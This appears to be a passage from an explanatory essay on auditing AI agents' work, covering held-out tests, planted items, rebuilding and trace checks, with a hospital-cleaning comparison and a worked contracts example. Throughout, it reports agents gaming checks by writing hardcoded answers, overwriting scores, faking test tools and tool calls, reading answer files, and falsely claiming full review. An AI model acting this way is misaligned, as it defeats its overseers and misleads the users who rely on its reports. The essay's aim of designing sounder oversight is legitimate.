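The agent also shouldn't be able to predict which work the auditor will check. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) describes a scheduler that chooses the best combination of checks for a given budget, then randomises which claims they cover. If one check catches a fake 60% of the time, another catches it 50% of the time, and their misses are independent, together they catch $1 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 80\%$ of fakes. Two checks that rely on the same log aren't independent, because forging that log defeats both.

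Letting the agent's report decide what to check is also risky. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) considers models that report which factors influenced their answers. If an auditor checks each factor in proportion to its reported importance, a model can avoid these checks by reporting no important factors. Giving every factor some minimum chance of being checked prevents this. In the contracts job, the auditor should likewise sample the contracts that the agent left off its list.

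### Five kinds of check

| Check | What a pass shows | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | The result works on cases the agent couldn't see | Writing fair new cases | Faults that no test covers |
| Planted items | The agent noticed items of that kind | Making plants that look real | Mistakes on the real items |
| Rebuilding and re-running | The submitted work really produces the result | Computing time and a separate machine | Copied work, and faults on inputs nobody ran |
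| Tracing every reported value | Each value came from a source or a calculation | Keeping and searching full traces | Misread sources and wrong calculations |
| Redoing a random sample | Roughly how often the answers are right | Expert time | Rare mistakes |

Held-out tests work best when the auditor can easily produce new cases. In most of Zeng and colleagues' tasks, the agent gets some public tests and the auditor scores its work on different ones. When an official test suite is already public, they also use altered copies of its tests. For example, they change the account balances in tests for the program that runs transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, so an agent that memorised the published answers would fail. In a web page layout task, one agent's program passed every public test but got the size of floating boxes wrong. Only two public tests covered that feature, compared with 22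 hidden ones.

*BOXBOX* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PerfRace, a set of 100 tasks in which agents try to make real software run faster without changing its results. One task uses SCC, a program that counts lines of code, and the job shown to the agent is to scan the Linux source code. While the team was developing the check, its own agent replaced SCC with a program that printed the stored Linux answer. This program passed on the Linux code but failed when the check ran it on SCC's own source code.

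Sometimes an auditor suspects that a submission is wrong even though it passes every test. In such cases, *TestJack* (2026) uses a "witness", a short test that shows the submission breaking a requirement of the task. A witness is better evidence than an AI judge's opinion because anyone can rerun it, including the agent's user.

Rebuilding matters because an agent can attack the test instead of doing the task. Zeng and colleagues found several attacks on early versions of their checks. A submission could leave a process running that overwrote the submission's score, or include a fake copy of a Java testing tool that reported every test as passed. The current checks rebuild the program from the agent's source files in a separate container (an isolated environment on a computer). They run it under an account that can't read the expected answers or write the score. If the build fails or some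 tests don't run, the stage scores zero.

Tan and colleagues pause the agent whenever it submits, copy its workspace into a temporary container with the hidden tests, and delete the copy afterwards. The process took six minutes on average for the unmodified programs. But a clean rebuild doesn't show who wrote the code. In one of Zeng's trial attacks, the submission contained the official version of the program hidden in a compressed file, unpacked it during the build and passed. The check now also looks for copied programs inside compressed files.

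Tracing reported numbers back to their source catches agents that never calculated them. The detector that Sediqin and colleagues built does this, but it rarely catches an invented number that the agent passes through its own code. The trace should also come from software that the agent can't change, because agents can fake tool calls. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

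Planted items and repeated work were used or proposed as checks before AI agents existed. Projects such as SETI@home, which searches radio signals for signs of alien life, split calculations among volunteers' computers and had to catch volunteers who sent back made-up answers. According to *Pipelined Algorithms to Detect Cheating in Long-Term Grid Computations* (2009), SETI@home gave the same work to more than one volunteer, which takes much more computing. Golle and Mironov proposed hiding planted items called "ringers" in the work, but their scheme suited only one kind of calculation.

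*Algorithmic Mechanisms for Reliable Internet-based Computing under Collusion* (2013) describes an approach by Du and colleagues, who gave each job to one worker and redid a few randomly chosen inputs. Redoing 5% of the items adds about 5% to the work, while giving every item to two workers doubles it. Whoever redoes the sample shouldn't see the agent's answers first.

An AI model can redo the work, but its findings need checking too. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), a model had to find absurd statements that researchers had planted in academic documents. When it was given more documents than it could handle, it reported absurd statements it had made up. Giving the model fewer documents at a time should help. Requiring an exact quotation for every finding should also help, because ordinary software can search the document for the quotation.

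### Trying to cheat the check first

Before using a check, the auditor should try to pass it without doing the work. Tan's team had an agent attack each PerfRace check while a human reviewer decided what to fix. The attacks covered six types:

- submitting nothing
- skipping part of the work
- writing the expected outputs into the code
- reusing stored results
- changing the protected inputs or tests
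- reading the checker's own data

One task asks agents to speed up Clippy, a tool that looks for mistakes in Rust programs. The attacking agent removed the part that tracks changes, so later runs reused an old result and looked very fast. The check now runs the job twice and requires evidence each time that Clippy redid the analysis.

All 100 tasks went through at least one attack, but 60 had only one on record. One attack is enough to catch an obvious hole, but a real agent may try something the team didn't think of. Zeng and colleagues also attacked their own checks, and they kept every successful attack as a test of the next version. In a task on encryption software, a program that reused its earlier outputs appeared to be 194 times faster than the original, while a legitimate reference solution was 38 times faster. The check now changes the inputs on every timed run.

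Some checks are designed so that an agent can't pass them without doing the task. One check of web page layout gives credit for an element only if all its values are right. On most pages, the most common layout setting is correct for most elements, so a program that always gave that answer would score well if each correct value earned a point. Another set of tests includes programs that are supposed to stop with an error, because otherwise an agent could pass by ignoring errors. Each new stage also includes tests that the previous stage's code fails, so an agent gets no credit for leaving the code unchanged.

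A check also has to accept good work, including work done in an unexpected way. *VerifierBench* (2026) examined 16 checks written by AI agents that rejected valid solutions. Eight of these checks imposed an unjustified rule and passed the agents' own trials only because the agents tried no solution that broke it. For the other eight, no correct solution had fully passed during the trials, but the agents submitted the checks anyway. The researchers selected these cases because they had failed, so the results don't show how common such faults are, but they do suggest trying each check on at least two correct solutions that differ in method or format.

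Building such tests takes time. Tan and colleagues started with 239 promising projects and ended with 100 tasks. Each task took nine hours to prepare on average, although half took no more than four and a half. That is reasonable for a job an agent will do every week, but for a single job, redoing a sample usually takes less work than building a test.

### False alarms and hidden requirements

When work fails a hidden test, the test may be wrong. Zeng and colleagues cite OpenAI's review of SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming tasks. Reviewers flagged 38% of the sampled tasks for unclear instructions and 61% for tests that might reject valid solutions. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 faults in its own checks, including 24 false negatives, where a check failed work it should have passed. The researchers had first blamed the model for 27 of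 the 28. For example, three models produced identical currency figures that contradicted the expected answer. The models had followed the instructions, but the expected answer included a scale factor that the instructions never mentioned.

Even an accurate check raises many false alarms when cheating is rare. Suppose agents cheat on 20 of 1,000 jobs, and the check catches 90% of cheats but wrongly flags 5% of honest jobs. It would flag 18 cheats and 49 honest jobs, so almost three-quarters of its flags would be wrong. Someone should therefore look more closely at a flagged job before calling it cheating. Sediqin's detector clears a run when the vote is split, which reflects the same concern but lets some cheats through.

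Faulty checks also waste the agent's time. In one of Tan's comparison runs, an AI-written check was meant to block changes submitted without evidence of an improvement. It searched the wrong folder for that evidence and blocked 473 submission requests over almost four hours, while the agent kept trying to repair evidence the check never read. A check should distinguish between work that fails and a check that could not run, and a person should see the second kind of failure quickly.

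A more basic objection to hidden tests is that an agent can fail them for not doing something nobody asked for. *Relic* (2026) answers this with the rule that "test instances may be hidden, but task requirements should not be". If the instructions ask for a program that reads JSON and CSV files, a hidden test can fairly use an unusual but valid JSON file, but not a YAML file.

That rule settles clear cases, but some requirements follow from the task without anyone writing them down. *TestJack* counts an unwritten requirement if it follows from the instructions together with the software's documented behaviour. People can still disagree about what follows. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) describes an AI judge that rated a set of instructions insufficient because a test assumed that a person was less than three metres tall, which the auditor shouldn't have to write down.

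Zeng and colleagues reduce such disputes by taking the instructions and the tests from the same source, such as a programming language's official manual. *Good Benchmarks* suggests that the auditor also check a test's fairness by temporarily adding hints to the instructions, naming the method, and seeing whether the agent can then pass. If it still fails, the test may accept only one hidden answer. After a failure, the auditor should also be able to point to the sentence in the instructions or documentation that the work violates. If she can't, she should drop the test.

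### Two hundred contracts

Suppose a company wants to know which of its supplier contracts renew automatically unless someone cancels them. It gives an agent a folder of 200 contracts. Ten of them are plants that the auditor wrote, each with a renewal clause. If the agent has an 80% chance of reading each contract and recognises every clause it reads, the chance that it finds all ten plants is

$$0.8^{10} \approx 11\%$$

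So the plants would expose this agent about nine times out of ten. An agent that reads 95% of the contracts would find all ten plants, and so escape notice, 60% of the time.

The formula optimistically assumes that an agent reports every clause it reads. Smyth and colleagues ran a similar test with 12 models. They gave agents folders of 100 to 519 files to review, with one to four planted defects in each folder. Agents reported a defect 83% of the time when all the evidence for it had appeared in their tool output, and 2% of the time otherwise.

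At that 83% rate, a pass mark of all ten plants would fail 84% of agents that read all 200 contracts. A pass mark of seven would pass 93% of them, but it would also pass 56% of agents that read only 80% of the contracts. Smyth's defects included wrong steps in mathematical proofs, which are probably harder to spot than a renewal clause, but the auditor should still find out how many plants a careful reader misses before she sets the pass mark.

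The trace is a better way to learn which contracts the agent read. In Smyth's tests, agents left at least one file unread in 68% of runs, and in just over half of those runs they explicitly claimed to have reviewed every file. A file counted as touched if the agent saw just one line that appeared nowhere else in the folder. Among the runs that touched every file, 18% still covered less than half of the lines. The auditor therefore needs to count pages or lines as well as opened files, and can use the plants to check whether the agent recognised what it read.

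Planted contracts work only if the agent can't tell them from real ones. If all ten have the same creation date, or use the phrase "renews automatically" when the real contracts say "continues for successive terms", an agent could find them with one search, scoring ten out of ten while missing many of the real clauses. The agent needn't be trying to cheat, since a keyword search is a natural way to begin. The auditor can copy clauses from real contracts of different ages, then ask a colleague to pick out the ten plants. Random guesses would be right one time in 20, so a colleague who does much better has found a difference that an agent might find too.

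Smyth's team tested their plants in three ways. A model that saw only the relevant files had to report the defect, and a model that saw repaired versions had to report no defect. If the evidence was spread over several files, a model that saw only some of them also had to report no defect. The contracts job would benefit from something like the repaired versions, because an agent can find every plant by listing all 200 contracts. The folder should therefore include decoys that the agent should not list, such as a contract that mentions renewal but requires both sides to agree to it.

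An agent that finds every planted contract may still have misjudged the real ones, whose clauses may be vaguer or spread over an appendix and an amendment. Suppose the agent lists 40 of the 190 real contracts. To check its judgment, a lawyer who hasn't seen the list reads 15 of the 40 listed contracts and 30 of the 150 others, chosen at random. At ten minutes a contract, that takes seven and a half hours, compared with 32 hours for all 190.

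Even if the lawyer finds no missed clause among the 30, the agent could still have missed about a dozen in the 150. With 13 missed clauses, a random sample of 30 would contain none of them just under 5% of the time. A company that can tolerate a few unwanted renewals may accept this. If a single missed clause could be ruinous, the company needs a much larger sample or a lawyer who reads everything. Either way, the auditor should remove the planted contracts from the list before anyone uses it to cancel contracts.

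### How far the hospital comparison holds

Predictable checks cause similar problems in hospital cleaning and AI agents' work. In Miami, staff in experienced units removed the visible powder far more often than the gel beside it. Zeng's agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed, although the hidden tests covered much more.

In both settings, it is also a problem when auditors belong to the team they are checking. When hospital supervisors checked their own department's work, their pass rate for surfaces was 30 percentage points higher than that of outside auditors. An agent that writes its own tests builds its misunderstandings into them. In a project on email software, one of Zeng's agents reversed part of a command to match a test it had written, even though this contradicted the specification in its workspace. Agents that passed the same stages tended to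 compare their work with something independent, such as an official test suite or the original program.

It is less clear that an AI judge favours models from the same developer. Sediqin's team used an OpenAI model as the judge, yet on their main benchmark it flagged another OpenAI model most often.

A missing fluorescent mark shows that somebody wiped a spot, but not that the surface is clean. Similarly, an opened file shows that an agent accessed it, but not that the agent checked its contents. Smyth and colleagues gave a model one proof with a faulty step and asked for the usual approval. In some runs, the model restated the step correctly without mentioning the change, approved the proof, and claimed to have checked it line by line. The trace would still show that the agent had opened the right file. The agent's own report adds little evidence, much like a signature in a cleaning log.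 Stages that Zeng's agents reported as complete, without naming a problem, still failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all stages.

The comparison fails in several ways that affect how to design a check:

| | Hospital cleaner | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Learning what the check looks for | May notice marks or hear about them | May open the test files and read every answer |
| Spread of a shortcut | From person to person | Through every copy of the same model |
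| Record of the work | A signature and a few marks | Potentially every command and file |
| Repeating the check | The next patient soon changes the room | The auditor can keep an exact copy and test it again |
| Effect of feedback | One person may change habits | Training can change the model everywhere |

An agent can find an answer file much faster than a cleaner can find a transparent mark. In one of Zeng's trial attacks, a program passed 62 of 133 cases by finding the expected outputs on the disk and reading them. Keeping the answer file on another machine protects it better than telling the agent not to look.

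If a sample shows that one copy of a model searched for keywords instead of reading, all 50 copies working on 50 folders may have done the same, whereas a cleaner who skips the light switches may have colleagues who don't. One confirmed shortcut is therefore a reason to recheck everything that model did on similar jobs. Agreement between copies is also weak evidence that an answer is right, because they can repeat the same mistake. The agreement between three different models on the currency figures was a better reason to doubt the expected answer.

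AI agents are easier to audit than hospital cleaners in some ways. Software can search an agent's trace in seconds to check whether it read a contract, whereas no hospital could film all the cleaning in every room and search the recordings for a missed door handle. The auditor can also restart the agent from the same point, change one detail and see whether it behaves differently.

### Keeping some checks out of training

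Feedback to a cleaner usually comes with an explanation, such as why door handles spread infection. Training an AI agent only makes whatever earned a good score more likely, whether that was reading the contracts or recognising the items the auditor planted. If recognising the planted items takes fewer steps, training may well favour it. Scores then rise while the real reviews stay the same or get worse, and the check no longer distinguishes between the two behaviours.

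The obvious precaution is to keep some checks for measurement only. A post on the Alignment Forum, *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, explains why with an analogy. If someone asks people to translate a phrase into French, the first to succeed probably speaks French. But if he offers a million pounds to the first person to say a particular sentence in French, a passer-by can look it up with ChatGPT. Passing no longer shows that someone speaks French, because the prize gives everyone a reason to find another way to pass.

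A reserved check helps only if it separates good models from bad ones fairly well. In the post's example, 1% of models are aligned, meaning that they pursue what their developers intended, and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass as any other. Passing then raises the chance that a model is aligned from 1% to about 2%, even if the check is kept secret.

A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects to dividing checks too neatly into those for training and those for measurement. Ordinary training already rewards many things related to good behaviour, and some checks are more useful for training than for measurement. This seems right for checks that are hard to fake, such as rebuilding a program and running it on fresh inputs. Plants are riskier to train on, because a model could learn how the auditor tends to write them.

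The reserved checks should also differ in kind from the ones used in training. A model that has learned to spot one auditor's plants will probably do well on 100 more by the same person, so a lawyer's reading of real contracts is a better reserved check. Developers can make a reserved check less reliable even without training on it. If they train ten versions of a model and release the one that scores best, they have selected for that score, though less strongly than training would.

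People who only use agents face a smaller version of the same problem. When work fails a hidden test, they can tell the agent which requirement it broke without showing it the test. If a user pastes the failed test into the next request, the agent can see it, and she has to write a new one. PerfRace reports whether a submission is correct and how fast it runs, but doesn't reveal the hidden cases. Smyth's team will share their planted defects only with vetted researchers, because a future model could learn them from a public copy.
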